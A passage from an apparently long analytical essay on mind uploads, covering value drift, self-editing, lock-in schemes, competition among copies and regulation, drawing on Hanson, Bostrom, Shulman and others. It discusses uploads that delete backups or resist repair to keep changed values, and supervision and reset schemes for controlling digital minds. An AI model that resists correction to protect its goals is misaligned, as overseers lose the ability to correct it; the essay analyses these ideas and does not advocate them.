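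One patient can't show how most people would behave, and other patients have had brain stimulation without becoming compulsive. But the case shows that a person can keep caring about her family, enough to ask them for help, and still fail to act on that concern. An upload wouldn't need surgery, since the equivalent of the dial would be a number in its program.

Goal preservation offers only limited protection here. Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" more narrowly, for an agent that keeps its utility function but corrupts the evidence or reward it receives from its surroundings. Their theorem doesn't rule this out. Their chess program might keep its goal and still hack the chessboard so that it always received the reward for winning. Similarly, an upload that wanted above all to feel loved could keep that value and surround itself with flattering puppets. One that wanted its daughter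 to love it would have a reason to refuse, because the puppets aren't its daughter.

The neuroscientist Koene, in *Embracing competitive developments*, predicts that some minds will learn to alter their reward mechanisms to get more reward over time, and says there is evidence that humans have begun to do so. He warns that a mind without a fixed, built-in purpose may become nihilistic, which could make it passive or lead it to end its own life. He also suggests that human intelligence may be so finely balanced that most modifications would endanger it. Koene nevertheless supports emulation, because access to every operation in a mind would let people try changes gradually and tentatively. His warning about nihilism is a philosophical deduction unsupported by data. Many people who think life has no ultimate purpose still get up and feed their children, presumably because their ordinary drives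 keep working. An upload that could switch those drives off would be less protected against passivity or suicide.

### Gandhi and the hundred pills

Gradual changes are safer than sudden ones only if someone notices when to stop. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the danger in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die. He is then offered another $1 million to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to murder by just 1 percent. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to kill anyone and the money could save lives.

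Suppose that Gandhi is always comfortable with becoming up to 5 points less reluctant than he currently is, but no more. The original Gandhi, at 100, would stop at 95. But after five pills he is at 95 and comfortable with 90, and once he reaches 90 he is comfortable with 85. After a hundred pills he has $100 million and no reluctance left. He agreed to take every pill, but the original Gandhi would have rejected all but the first five.

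A realistic agent in Everitt's sense would not fall into this trap, because it would predict the later pills before taking the first. One reader similarly argued that Gandhi should treat his first decision as a decision about the whole series of offers. If he can't bind himself to stop, he should turn down even the first million. The example is therefore most relevant to uploads that plan imperfectly, as people do. It also assumes that the offers continue and that a person's tolerance for further change shifts as he changes. Someone who compared each new offer with a written description of his original character might stop in time, as long as he still cared about the description.

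An upload could take the equivalent of these pills without a bribe. Each edit might make it slightly more productive but slightly less patient with slow people, including the daughter.

### Could an upload become smarter and want the same things?

Many volunteers would probably want to be more intelligent after uploading. In an online debate about emulation and AI safety, one participant argued that this would almost certainly alter their values. Nobody has an exact theory of what a person's preferences are or where they are stored in the brain, so nobody can check that an improvement leaves them unchanged. Developers could either make almost no improvements or accept some drift with each upgrade. The uploads might eventually become intelligent enough to solve this problem, but the preferences they could then protect would already have changed.

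An opponent replied that people want the preferences they would have if they were wiser, not exactly the ones they have now, and that an actual upgrade might reveal those wiser preferences better than any theory could. He also pointed out that human preferences have always changed and that the argument doesn't estimate how likely a bad outcome is. The first participant answered that an upgraded mind has no reason to correct its errors and return to the original's preferences, so the errors accumulate.

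How quickly small changes in values accumulate depends on whether they point in the same direction. Suppose the upload starts with a weight of 0.52 on family over work, and each upgrade shifts the weight by about 0.02. If the shifts are random, they partly cancel, and the typical change after 100 upgrades is 0.02 × √100 = 0.2. If every shift is towards work, the weight reaches zero after 26 upgrades. A consistent bias towards work seems quite possible, because the upload would probably keep the upgrades that made it more effective at its job.

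A drug experiment suggests that the ability to think and the wish to think are hard to separate. In 2020 Andrew Westbrook and colleagues gave healthy volunteers methylphenidate, which some students take to help them study. It made participants more willing to do demanding mental work for money, apparently by making them more sensitive to the benefits of the work than to the effort it required. So a drug that people take to think better can work partly by changing what seems worth doing. But the change was temporary, and the study did not show that it affected what participants cared about most. Other ways of improving thinking, such as learning statistics, usually leave people's friendships intact.

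Dearnaley fears the same process in a whole society. He expects advanced AI to bring drugs, implants, genetic engineering and persuasion powerful enough to change almost any human want. He compares AI systems that do whatever people want, while also influencing what they want, to a self-driving car that steers by a weathervane on its own bonnet. Evolved human nature currently pulls cultures back from their extremes, but people who could edit human nature would lose that restraint. Most people might approve of every step and still end up with values that nobody alive today would recognise as human. He guesses that the chance of this is roughly 50 percent. He adds that uploads would have even better means of changing themselves and fewer practical limits.

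One of several objections from Dearnaley's readers was that he had confused terminal values with instrumental ones. On this view, new facts should change only instrumental values, and a sensible agent would lock its terminal values in place as soon as it could. Dearnaley answered that people can't sort their wants so neatly, and that many don't protect even their deepest goals. For example, many Christians have a terminal goal of becoming better Christians, which involves changing their other goals.

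The same reader thought that an AI clever enough to cause the problem would notice and prevent it. Dearnaley replied that an AI devoted to what people currently want would have no reason to prefer what their ancestors wanted. This is a good reply only if developers build the AI that way. They could instead build one that gave some weight to what earlier generations would have accepted.

Another reader expected change to stop once people resolved the contradictions in their moral views. Dearnaley doubted it, since fashions change without resolving anything. Another suggestion was that uploads could keep biological people living under roughly natural conditions and base their own priorities on what those people chose. Dearnaley thought this would slow the uploads' drift, since they could refuse to adopt a strange new preference. But the biological people might drift too, and the uploads would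 have the power to change them.

### What could hold values in place?

The simplest safeguard is a backup. If the woman's upload saved a copy of itself on its first day, no later edit could destroy the record of what it had valued, provided that the file survived. But a backup has no effect until someone runs it, and the argument for goal preservation implies that an upload that had stopped caring about the daughter would have a reason to leave the file closed or even delete it. If the upload did restore the old version, it would lose whatever it had learned since, including things the old version would have wanted to know.

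The upload could instead let the saved copy veto its edits. This would stop Gandhi's slide, because the original Gandhi would judge every pill. He would accept the pill that took him to 95 and refuse the one that took him to 94, even if the Gandhi at 95 was comfortable taking it. The veto fails if the copy doesn't understand the proposed edit, which becomes more likely as the world changes and the upload becomes more intelligent.

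Asking a copy to approve edits also fails if the upload can keep asking. Suppose a misleading presentation has a 5 percent chance of persuading a copy to approve a harmful edit. If the upload can start 50 fresh copies and try a different presentation on each, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. Requiring a majority of 11 copies would cut the risk to about six in a million for each presentation if the copies' mistakes were independent. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because identical minds that heard the same argument would tend to make the same mistake.

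Alexander's remedy is to commit in advance. Gandhi swears to take only five pills, or gives his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a boundary a *Schelling fence*, after the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of an arbitrary point that everyone treats as special. The fence lets Gandhi keep $5 million and most of his pacifism. But it has to restrain him after the fifth pill, when he would rather have set it at 90 percent of his original pacifism and could earn another $95 million by ignoring it. The possessions also have to be things he will still value. If he had pledged money meant for famine relief, the threat to destroy it would lose its force as the pills made him care less about other people's lives.

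A commitment that relies on another person fails if that person gives in. Portenoy's patient relied on her family, and they gave the device back. The upload could give the daughter a digital key needed to edit its values, and have her wait a day before using it. At a thousand times human speed, that day would last the upload almost three years. A passing craving would probably be over by then, but if the edit was meant to relieve pain, the upload would have been in pain that whole time.

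The most ambitious scheme for keeping values fixed is meant for institutions, though it could use uploads. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, would make it possible to preserve detailed values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. *Lock-in* here means fixing a set of values so firmly that later minds cannot change them. Their scheme separately protects the stored values and the way agents interpret them.

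Digital error correction can protect an upload's stored data. If each copy of a bit has a 1 percent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and among five about 0.001 percent. Better codes achieve the same reliability with less space, and voting can also correct errors during computation. Keeping copies in many places protects against fires and earthquakes. It would therefore be easier to protect an upload's values from small hardware faults than from most other threats.

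Error correction can't prevent a change that results from the program working properly. If the upload becomes cynical because its brain learned from a betrayal, every stored bit may be exactly what the program intended. Finnveden and his co-authors recognise that human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so new experiences can shift them. They would therefore consult minds that haven't had those experiences. For an unfamiliar or important decision, an institution would start several copies of an original mind from storage, give them the relevant facts in different orders and have them discuss what to do. Other systems would supervise and test the ones at work. (An institution could also reset its workers often.)

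They suggest three signs that a mind has drifted. The mind may contradict a value that the original stated clearly. A less-informed copy, given a fair summary of the mind's plans, may be confident that the mind has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken. Or the mind's judgement may depend on the order in which it heard the arguments. The third could be a problem from the beginning if the original was an ordinary person, because people's judgements already depend on such things.

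The scheme would probably protect simple rules well. A newly started copy of the woman could recognise a plan to harm the daughter without much briefing. It would have more trouble deciding whether a merger of two uploads counted as a death. It would first have to learn about a world the original had never seen, and that learning might change its values. If the copies couldn't agree, the institution could choose a safe compromise and keep other minds away from the troublesome argument. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

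The institution must also be powerful enough to stop outsiders from destroying it or changing its rules. Finnveden and his co-authors are more confident about data storage and defence than about preventing drift. They think it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years unless it met aliens. They prefer newly designed AI to emulations for this purpose, because emulations drift and copies of one person may each pursue their own happiness. A single upload renting space on someone else's computer would have almost none of the protections they describe.

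### The price of staying the same

Some lock-in might be useful. A permanent rule against harming the daughter would protect her from the upload's bad moods, its upgrades and anyone who tried to bribe it. *AGI and Lock-in* gives basic human rights as an example of something a society might want to make permanent, and adds that some stability may be needed to prevent worse values from being locked in later.

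The strongest reason against locking a whole set of values is that it may contain mistakes. If a slaveholder had uploaded himself in 1800 and fixed his values, he would still hold them today. A defender of lock-in could answer, as Dearnaley's critic did, that many racists rely on false beliefs about other people and change their behaviour when they learn the truth, so their terminal values needn't change. Learning the truth might have changed how some slaveholders behaved, but not one who wanted his own race to rule for its own sake. A person about to fix her values can't be sure which of them are mistaken in the same way.

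Lock-in can also preserve values that would not survive reflection. Finnveden and his co-authors note that those who enforce such values could prevent people from reflecting on them. Uploading would also remove death as a limit on bad rulers, though this limit may be weaker than it sounds. Finnveden and his co-authors cite a forthcoming analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing.

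*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. The same standard would suit an upload's safeguards, which could block bribes, addictions and hasty edits while letting the upload change its mind after meeting new people or hearing better arguments. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes something similar for societies, which would resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. Dearnaley has considered a softer version, in which AI systems would treat it as a drawback when a society's values moved further from those of a chosen date. He admits that this would be presumptuous, because the values of any date include prejudices that later generations may regret.

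A partial lock seems better than a complete one for a first upload. It could forbid a short list of acts that the woman was sure she wanted to rule out, leave her other values open to change, and require that she always be able to reconsider. But someone has to decide what counts as reflection and what as manipulation, and the upload's own judgement about that may also change.

All of this assumes that the upload chooses its own edits. A company that owned the hardware could change the upload's values overnight, for example to make it devoted to the company, and then apply every safeguard described above to the new values. The backups would contain the edited mind, the saved copy with the veto would approve of the company, and error correction would preserve the imposed loyalty. The upload would say it was happy if asked, and it would have a sincere reason to resist repair, because by its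 new values the repair would be a loss. The daughter could discover the change only if she had a copy from before the edit, stored where the company couldn't reach it, and a computer to run it on.

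## What would competition among copies select for?

The values of a population of uploads could change even if no upload changed its own. Suppose a research company runs 99 copies of the woman and one copy of a colleague who cares only about his work. Every copy has fixed its values for good. But the woman's copies stop work in the evening to call the daughter, while the colleague's copy keeps working, so the company starts ordering more copies of him.

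Suppose the number of his copies grows 10 percent faster each month than the number of hers. The ratio of his copies to hers begins at 1/99, and after *n* months it is

(1/99) × 1.1ⁿ.

There are as many of her copies as his when 1.1ⁿ = 99, so *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 months. The last column of the table gives the population's average weight on family over work, assuming each of her copies has a weight of 0.52 and each of his has zero.

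| Month | His share of the copies | Average weight on family |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.51 |
| 12 | 3% | 0.50 |
| 24 | 9% | 0.47 |
| 36 | 24% | 0.40 |
| 48 | 50% | 0.26 |
| 72 | 91% | 0.05 |
| 96 | 99% | 0.01 |

No mind's values change in this process, so it isn't value drift. Backups, vetoes and error correction wouldn't slow it down, because they protect the values of individual uploads and don't affect how many copies the company orders.

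The size of the colleague's advantage matters much more than his starting share. If he began as one copy in a million, he would reach half the population in about 145 months, only three times as long as if he began at 1 percent. If his advantage were 1 percent a month instead of 10, going from 1 percent of the population to half would take more than 38 years. A value that puts its holders at only a slight disadvantage could therefore last a long time.

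### Whom would investors copy?

Hanson made the economic argument in 1994. His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether she has copies. Someone offers to pay for one. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which requires wages that cover its hardware loan and some minimum standard of living. She keeps agreeing as long as contract lawyers earn more than that. But each copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so wages fall until they approach the lowest amount that any capable upload in the trade will accept. By then, many of the other lawyers have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of one person.

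Suppose three equally good lawyers would agree to be copied if each copy earned at least $50, $20 and $5 a day, respectively, above the cost of its hardware. The wage settles near $5 above that cost, and the third lawyer's copies fill the profession. Hanson concludes that the most common values among uploads would soon be those of the few early uploads with the most extreme values. These uploads would be capable, accept low pay and value life even when it is hard. Investors would speed this up by looking for such people, because they would be the most likely to repay a loan.

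Hanson expects that, over many rounds of copying, the families of copies that spread would be those that earned the highest long-term return on everything they spent, including on training and rest. They would give up any pleasure that didn't pay for itself. He doesn't expect uploads to become as poor or as numerous as possible. A family that multiplied just because it liked company would grow quickly and then run short of money. He thinks the wish to raise children would be among the hardest to change, though children would be a poor investment when an adult copy can start work immediately.

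Competition would also change attitudes to death. Suppose it costs $1,000 to run a copy on a project that has a one in ten chance of earning $20,000. If the project fails, the copy can't pay for its computer and stops running. An upload that regards this as death turns the project down. Another might accept because it sees stopping as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party, a comparison Hanson makes. Over a hundred such projects, the second upload's family of copies can expect to gain $100,000, which it can spend on more copies.

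Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em* (an "em" is an emulation), developed the argument into a detailed forecast that assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He expects almost all wages to be within a factor of four of the cost of running an upload by the time developers have scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. He also expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, who are about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions.

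These uploads work perhaps 12 hours a day. Compared with people now, they are more often married, religious, conscientious, agreeable and calm. Because they are poor, their values resemble those of farming societies, with more respect for honour, order, hierarchy and work, and less interest in leisure, travel and variety. But they are still recognisably human. Hanson thinks brains are too complex for anyone to remove a major human capacity without doing damage, although uploads might be less inclined towards art, sex or parenting.

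The traits come from research on which workers are most productive today, so that part of the portrait has data behind it. Applying it to uploads is less secure. Married people may do better at work partly because their spouses help them, and a copy of a married man arrives without his wife unless someone pays to run her too. (Hanson does expect firms to copy whole teams together.)

The woman might also do better in this competition than the company's orders suggest. If she works hard because she wants to leave her daughter a cure, her devotion makes her more productive, and only the evening calls reduce her output. Employers see what an upload produces, so one that works out of love for a child would be as good a candidate for copying as an equally productive one that loves its work.

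### What would happen to play, art and love?

Selection might go further than Hanson expects. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes a future in which the fittest minds do nothing but repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". People joke, dance, make friends and play games for their own sake. These inclinations helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help uploads win contracts.

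Bostrom explains why competition hasn't already removed such pleasures. Human tastes evolved in conditions that no longer exist. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate constantly to sperm banks, and few men do. If today's conditions lasted long enough, people with a direct desire for offspring, or an instinctive dislike of birth control, would become more common. Humans reproduce too slowly for this to have happened yet, but uploads could reproduce in a moment.

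Art and humour might survive because they are ways of showing off. A peacock's tail is useless except as proof that its owner is healthy enough to carry it, and a good joke may be evidence of a good mind. Bostrom doubts this would preserve much art or humour. Animals often show off to attract mates, but uploads don't need mates to reproduce. An upload could also hire an auditor to inspect its mind and certify its abilities, which would take less effort than writing poetry. And some ways of showing off have no value in themselves. Chiefs among the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, for example, competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

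An upload that refused to give up its pleasures wouldn't necessarily die out. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Scott Alexander gives the example of an upload with $10 in savings that earn 1 percent a year. If running at normal speed costs $100 a year, the upload could run at a thousandth of that speed for 10 cents a year and live on the interest. It would experience only about a week every twenty years, and a war could destroy its computer before it had experienced much time at all. Bostrom would call this outcome a disaster even if such uploads survived indefinitely, because the busier minds would take most of the universe's resources and use them for nothing worthwhile.

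Peter McCluskey raises two good objections in *Ems Evolve* (2017), a post on his blog Bayesian Investor. He argues that minds could enjoy hard work without losing much that he values. He also thinks that once they had turned the nearby matter into efficient computers and sent probes to colonise the rest of the universe, they would have no reason to keep working and could devote themselves to fun.

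The other objection, which Paul Christiano makes in *Why might the future be good* (2013), is that competition may select for patience rather than selfishness. In a passage quoted in *Are selection forces selecting for or against altruism*, he predicts that the most influential people in a thousand years will be "those who today cared what happens in a thousand years". An upload that spends its income on pleasure now has less to invest. But one that wants malaria ended everywhere and one that wants the universe full of its own copies could both save every spare dollar for centuries. Their savings would grow equally fast, so competition wouldn't favour either goal until they started spending.

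This works only if keeping a kind goal doesn't put the upload at a disadvantage in the meantime. If the upload that cares about malaria refuses to work for a company that pollutes rivers, it earns slightly less, and the growth formula applies to it. McCluskey notes that even the storage space taken up by instructions for valuing fun could matter over enough rounds of copying, though he thinks uploads could probably agree to accept such a small disadvantage.

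### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman expects competition to favour his self-sacrificing groups of copies, which he calls *superorganisms*. Their main advantage is that they let someone delete them.

People are rested and interested, and so work at their best, only part of the time. An employer could save an upload at its freshest moment, start a copy for each short task and delete the copy when the task was done. Suppose an upload costs $1 an hour to run. An ordinary one works 12 hours out of 24 at an average of 70 percent of its best, so each day it does the equivalent of 8.4 hours of its best work. A series of fresh copies on the same computer does 24 hours of it. If competition pushed the price of an hour of best work down to $1.20, the ordinary upload would earn about $10 a day and cost $24 to run. These numbers leave out the time each new copy needs to learn about its task, but Shulman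 thinks the real gain could be severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

He thinks better training could bring even larger gains. A superorganism could teach thousands of copies by different methods, start the next round from those that learned most, and delete the rest. It could test simulated drugs and surgery in the same way. Most of these experiments would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so an upload that cared about its own survival would refuse.

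Deleting copies also keeps their values from changing. The group could learn a candidate's loyalties by subjecting copies to exhaustive psychological tests, staging situations that tempted them to be disloyal, and observing the software directly. Each working copy of the saved file would then run only briefly before a fresh one replaced it, so its experiences would not have time to change its mind. An army or a police force could have millions of members who all kept the motives of one tested upload.

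Few people would volunteer to be deleted, but selection could start with only a few. Some people already think that psychological similarity is what matters in survival, so they would see deletion as losing only a few hours of memory. Others would die for a cause, and might do so repeatedly if another copy could take up their lives afterwards. Even an upload that cared only about its own descendants would have a reason to encourage solidarity. If it made two copies and cared equally about both, it would want them to care equally about each other.

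Shulman imagines a war in which the side that attacks first destroys the other but loses 90 percent of its own population to retaliation. That loss would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could regard it as routine because it already deletes and replaces its members every day.

Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, accepts that some sharing of values is useful but doubts that it would go as far as Shulman suggests. Loyalty is strong within families and small teams but weak across nations, even though evolution and culture have had a long time to strengthen it. People with identical values can still coordinate badly. And a mind's values may not be a small, separate part that someone can hold constant while the rest of the mind adapts to a job.

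Innovation is a particular problem for a group that keeps restarting from one saved mind. A copy that spends a year on heart surgery learns things that a copy in accounting doesn't, and nobody may be able to merge the two. If the group goes back to a single version that is good on average across tasks, rival specialists may beat it at each one. Hanson thinks the contracts mentioned earlier would provide most of the benefits anyway. Farmers worked hard for centuries simply because they would starve if their land produced too little. Uploads would also need property rights to protect them from other families of copies, and applying the same rules within a family would take little extra effort.

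Hanson seems right that Shulman hasn't shown that a few superorganisms would take over the world, but they disagree less about deletion than their exchange suggests. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most work to be done by short-lived copies that start in the morning and end or retire by the close of the day, because this cuts costs by a factor of two or three. Both forecasts therefore imply that competition would select for people who don't mind losing a day's memories. They differ on whether such people would also have to put the group's interests above their own.

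### Would employers choose docile uploads?

Hanson's colleague, the economist Caplan (2016), thinks the most copied uploads would be submissive slaves with little personality. He expects that most people wouldn't see uploads as human, so the law wouldn't protect them. Biological people would choose whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Caplan argues that the only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is that the owner doesn't know how much the worker can do. With uploads, the owner could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieved, and demand as much from all the others under threat of torture. If the owner had picked docile people to copy, there would be little danger of a revolt.

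Hanson answered in *The Future of Slavery* (Overcoming Bias) by reviewing the economics of slavery. Owners used pain and close control mostly for simple work, such as rowing galleys, mining silver and picking cotton. When a job required judgement or creativity, or gave a slave chances for sabotage, they often allowed more freedom and let the slave keep some of the income. Most modern jobs are complex, and Hanson expects uploads' jobs to be more so. He also found that psychologists treat docility as part of passivity, a trait that goes with anxiety, agreeableness and a lack of openness to new ideas. Of these, only agreeableness suggests better performance in most jobs today.

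In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson says that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and asks Caplan to name any productive workers who are. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan's best counterexample was the Soviet nuclear scientists, who did very complex work under coercion. Caplan concedes, though, that slave labour under Stalin and Hitler was usually unproductive. Hanson also points out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first uploads would be either volunteers who expected decent treatment or victims killed for the scan.

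A biological owner would also find it hard to supervise fast uploads. In a comment on Caplan's essay, McCluskey noted that an owner who checked once a day on uploads running a thousand times faster than people would leave them alone for about three of their years at a time. He compared them to the crews of long sea voyages a few centuries ago. Owning uploads as slaves might not be profitable either. If an upload costs $1 an hour to run and free uploads will work for $1.01, an owner saves one cent an hour, and monitoring could easily cost more than that.

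Alexander sees a weakness in the comparison with historical slavery. Slave owners could not alter a worker's brain, but an upload's employer might control its reward system and concentration, and so supply the motivation that slavery usually destroys. This would combine editing with selection, because employers would still choose which edited versions to copy.

Employers could also select for docility without owning anyone, since a company choosing between two equally capable free uploads might prefer the one that never asks for time off. Caplan's prediction seems most plausible for routine tasks, where obedience barely reduces performance. It is much weaker for research or management, because a scientist who never disagrees with her employer is less likely to notice the employer's mistakes. The uploads doing the two kinds of job could end up very different, and copies of a single docile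 upload could fill every routine job that suited it.

### Could redesigned minds replace human-like ones?

If selection acted on altered minds as well as copies of existing people, it might favour minds that no longer resembled anyone. Bostrom imagines uploads that save effort by hiring specialised programs. An upload first rents a program to do the arithmetic for its accounts, then one to put its thoughts into words, and then one to make decisions about its life. Each step makes it more competitive. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves are pursuing a hobby, because renting the programs is cheaper. Eventually, the economy might consist of connected programs and contain no complete human-like mind.

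In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala compares such minds to Spiegelman's monster. In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put a virus's genetic material in test tubes with everything needed to copy it. It no longer had to infect cells, so shorter strands that had lost the genes for infection were copied faster and took over. Sotala expects technology to remove similar constraints from people, so that those who discard the traits they no longer need will outcompete those who keep them. The experiment is evidence that selection can strip away unused parts, but getting copied in a test tube is a much simpler task than doing a lawyer's work.

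In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson argues that human-like minds would have a head start over anything radically new because they already fit the world's languages, companies, laws and governments. Critics say human minds have biases and unreliable memories and are hard to modify. Hanson replies that such general arguments would count just as much against existing kinds of software. When he polled his Twitter followers, only about a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly to existing kinds. The respondents mainly expected some entirely new kind to beat both.

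One of Hanson's readers thought small cuts would be enough to make the winners strange. An employer could remove a help-line worker's sensitivity to insults, or a programmer's sex drive and wish for glory. Neither change requires a new kind of mind, and each would save computing power or trouble. The head start Hanson described would not prevent this, because the altered uploads would still speak the language and understand the law. That head start is also smaller than when he wrote, because developers now train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, so systems not based on a human brain can also use human language and work within human institutions.

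### Would copying be free and wages low?

The forecasts assume that someone can copy an upload whenever copying is profitable. A law could require the upload's consent for every copy, or limit each person to a fixed number of copies. Selection would be much slower if the authorities could enforce such a law.

Theft would make this selection faster and less predictable. Hanson warns that pirates who stole a single copy of an upload might make millions more and torture them into working in secret. The uploads that were easiest to steal would multiply this way, so people who are careless about security or too trusting might become common even if they had no other advantage. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights in computing time, and more likely to be destabilising if computing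 time were easy to steal.

Low wages depend on how fast the population can grow. A minimum income for every upload might protect those who wanted time for music or children, but only if copying were limited. Bostrom points out that such a scheme would quickly go bankrupt if uploads could make as many copies as they liked. Suppose a fund can support a million uploads and each upload makes one copy a month. A single upload and its descendants would use up the fund in 20 months, since 2²⁰ is just over a million.

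Both limits would have to hold wherever there were computers. If they held, the company in the first example could still prefer the colleague, but his copies couldn't take over, and the woman's copies would have the money to keep calling the daughter.

### Could rules control the selection?

Bostrom thinks trying to prevent dangerous types of mind from appearing would fail, because some living people would already make huge numbers of copies and give up leisure if they could, so selection could start with them. He prefers to change which types succeed. A government could tax the use of outsourced mental functions and subsidise minds that keep their human interests. In the growth example, a tax that cancelled the colleague's entire advantage would keep his share at 1 percent indefinitely. If the tax only cut his advantage from 10 percent to 1 percent, his share would take about 38 years to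 reach half.

A single country would find such a tax hard to keep. Shulman expects economies with uploads to double within weeks, so a small difference in growth could soon become a large difference in power. If two countries start out equal, and one doubles every month while the other takes two months, the first is 64 times as large after a year. The slower country might drop its rules before that happened. Bostrom therefore argues that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single highest authority, could control the process. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that people enforced.

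Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, names two conditions besides a world government that might be enough to keep competition from deciding the future. States could make strong agreements with one another, or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its more competitive neighbours. If competition will decide the future unless at least one of these three conditions holds, anyone can calculate a minimum risk from their own estimates. Suppose someone gives a world government a 30 percent chance, strong agreements a 40 percent chance if there is no world government, and easy defence a 50 percent chance if there is neither. Their probability that competition decides the future should then be at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 percent.

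Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land and usually won when the two groups fought over it. No one could have organised a worldwide decision to remain hunter-gatherers. Modern states have more control. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, even though Assadi thinks this makes them less competitive.

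Shulman suggests that the uploads most likely to win the competition could also help end it. Two rival states could send joint teams of loyal copies to inspect each other for treaty breaches. The treaty would limit the inspectors to short, public messages, and resetting the inspectors often would prevent them from passing on military secrets. But the same methods could keep a dictatorship in power permanently.

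A global agreement might not need perfect enforcement. On his blog Bayesian Investor, McCluskey proposes letting uploads that break the agreement reach 1 or 2 percent of the population before anyone suppresses them, much as the police keep crime to a tolerable level. If a change to an existing upload brought only a small advantage, the fastest uploads would have plenty of time to react. At a thousand times human speed, the 48 months in the first example would last 4,000 subjective years. McCluskey is less hopeful about enforcement, because inspectors would need to examine almost any software and understand it well enough not to be fooled. He also thinks waiting wouldn't work if uploading itself destroyed the valuable thing, because uploads would then have such an advantage over biological people that nobody could stop them after they reached 1 percent.

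Hanson doubts that a ban on uploading would do more than delay it, since some country would eventually go ahead. He would rather tax uploads and their copies and give the money to people whose wages had fallen. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* questions whether biological people would keep any income once uploads were so much more capable. On that view, there is a case for delaying some of the research until people know whether uploading is a good idea, though the research also benefits medicine.

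### What if trained AI takes the jobs first?

Hanson's forecast depends on uploads arriving while human-level intelligence is still scarce. In *The Age of Em*, he assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human ability by then. He reached this view by asking experienced researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the way to human level. At the lower rate, reaching human level would take 400 years, while he thought emulation might take about a century.

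On Slate Star Codex in 2016, Scott Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside surveys in which AI researchers expected human-level AI within 50 years, but had accepted a few futurists' hopes about brain scanning. He also noted that engineers usually solve a problem without copying biology. For example, cars don't have artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane didn't flap its wings.

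The evidence since then favours Alexander. By late 2026, trained AI systems can write software, prove new mathematical results and complete technical tasks that take skilled people hours, although people still supervise much of the work. Nobody has emulated even the worm. AI could still stall before it can do every job, but its developers are far ahead of anyone trying to emulate a human brain.

If AI matches human abilities before uploading works, the main reason to copy uploads disappears. Suppose a task costs $1 in computing time when an upload does it and 20 cents when a trained AI does it equally well. Even an upload that asks for nothing beyond its running costs is five times as expensive as the AI. No investor will lend it the money for copies, however hard-working or docile it is, so the lawyer in Hanson's example would never receive her first offer.

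Uploads would then exist because somebody wanted them to, and selection would depend on who paid for them. Some would live on their own savings, others on money from relatives, charities or governments. An upload that donors found charming might get more copies than one that worked harder. Rich uploads could pay for their own copies, so those that most enjoyed having copies would become more common. The woman's love for her daughter might be an advantage if her daughter paid for the computer.

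Some paid work might remain for uploads. Patients could insist on a human therapist, or the law could require a human judge and count uploads as human. Governments that feared powerful AI might also restrict it but allow uploads, which would recreate the labour shortage that Hanson assumed. His argument would then apply to whatever jobs were left, with fewer copies and slower growth.

Competition could still reshape minds, but most of them would be AI systems. Assadi describes the same process for digital minds in general, which might evolve to concentrate better, enjoy their work more or fear failure more. He also thinks advanced AI could stop this evolution, using methods like those Finnveden and his co-authors propose for lock-in.

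How suddenly uploads would appear depends partly on whether they come before or after advanced AI. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would probably be safer if it came early, because slow computers would make its effects gradual. If uploads come after advanced AI, the first ones may run on hardware fast enough for thousands of copies at once. How many copies anyone could make, and of whom, would then depend on rules already written by AI systems or the people who controlled them.

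## What if uploads came to hold foreign values?

Suppose the woman's upload ends up wanting only to prove theorems. It still has all her memories and can recite her daughter's first words, but it cares no more about them than about a stranger's memories. When its owners say they may delete it on Friday, it asks where to save its notes and goes back to work. It could have become this way through a copying error, what felt like a century of isolation, a careless edit, or a market that rewarded tireless workers.

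An upload has *foreign values* if the original person would not recognise its terminal values as her own or endorse them on reflection. Her daughter would want to know whether the upload was still her mother. A court would have to decide what rights it had, and anyone who felt responsible for it would wonder whether its life was going well. Psychologists have some data on how people judge identity when someone's character changes, but beyond that there are only philosophical arguments, because nobody has met such an upload.

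### Is it still the woman?

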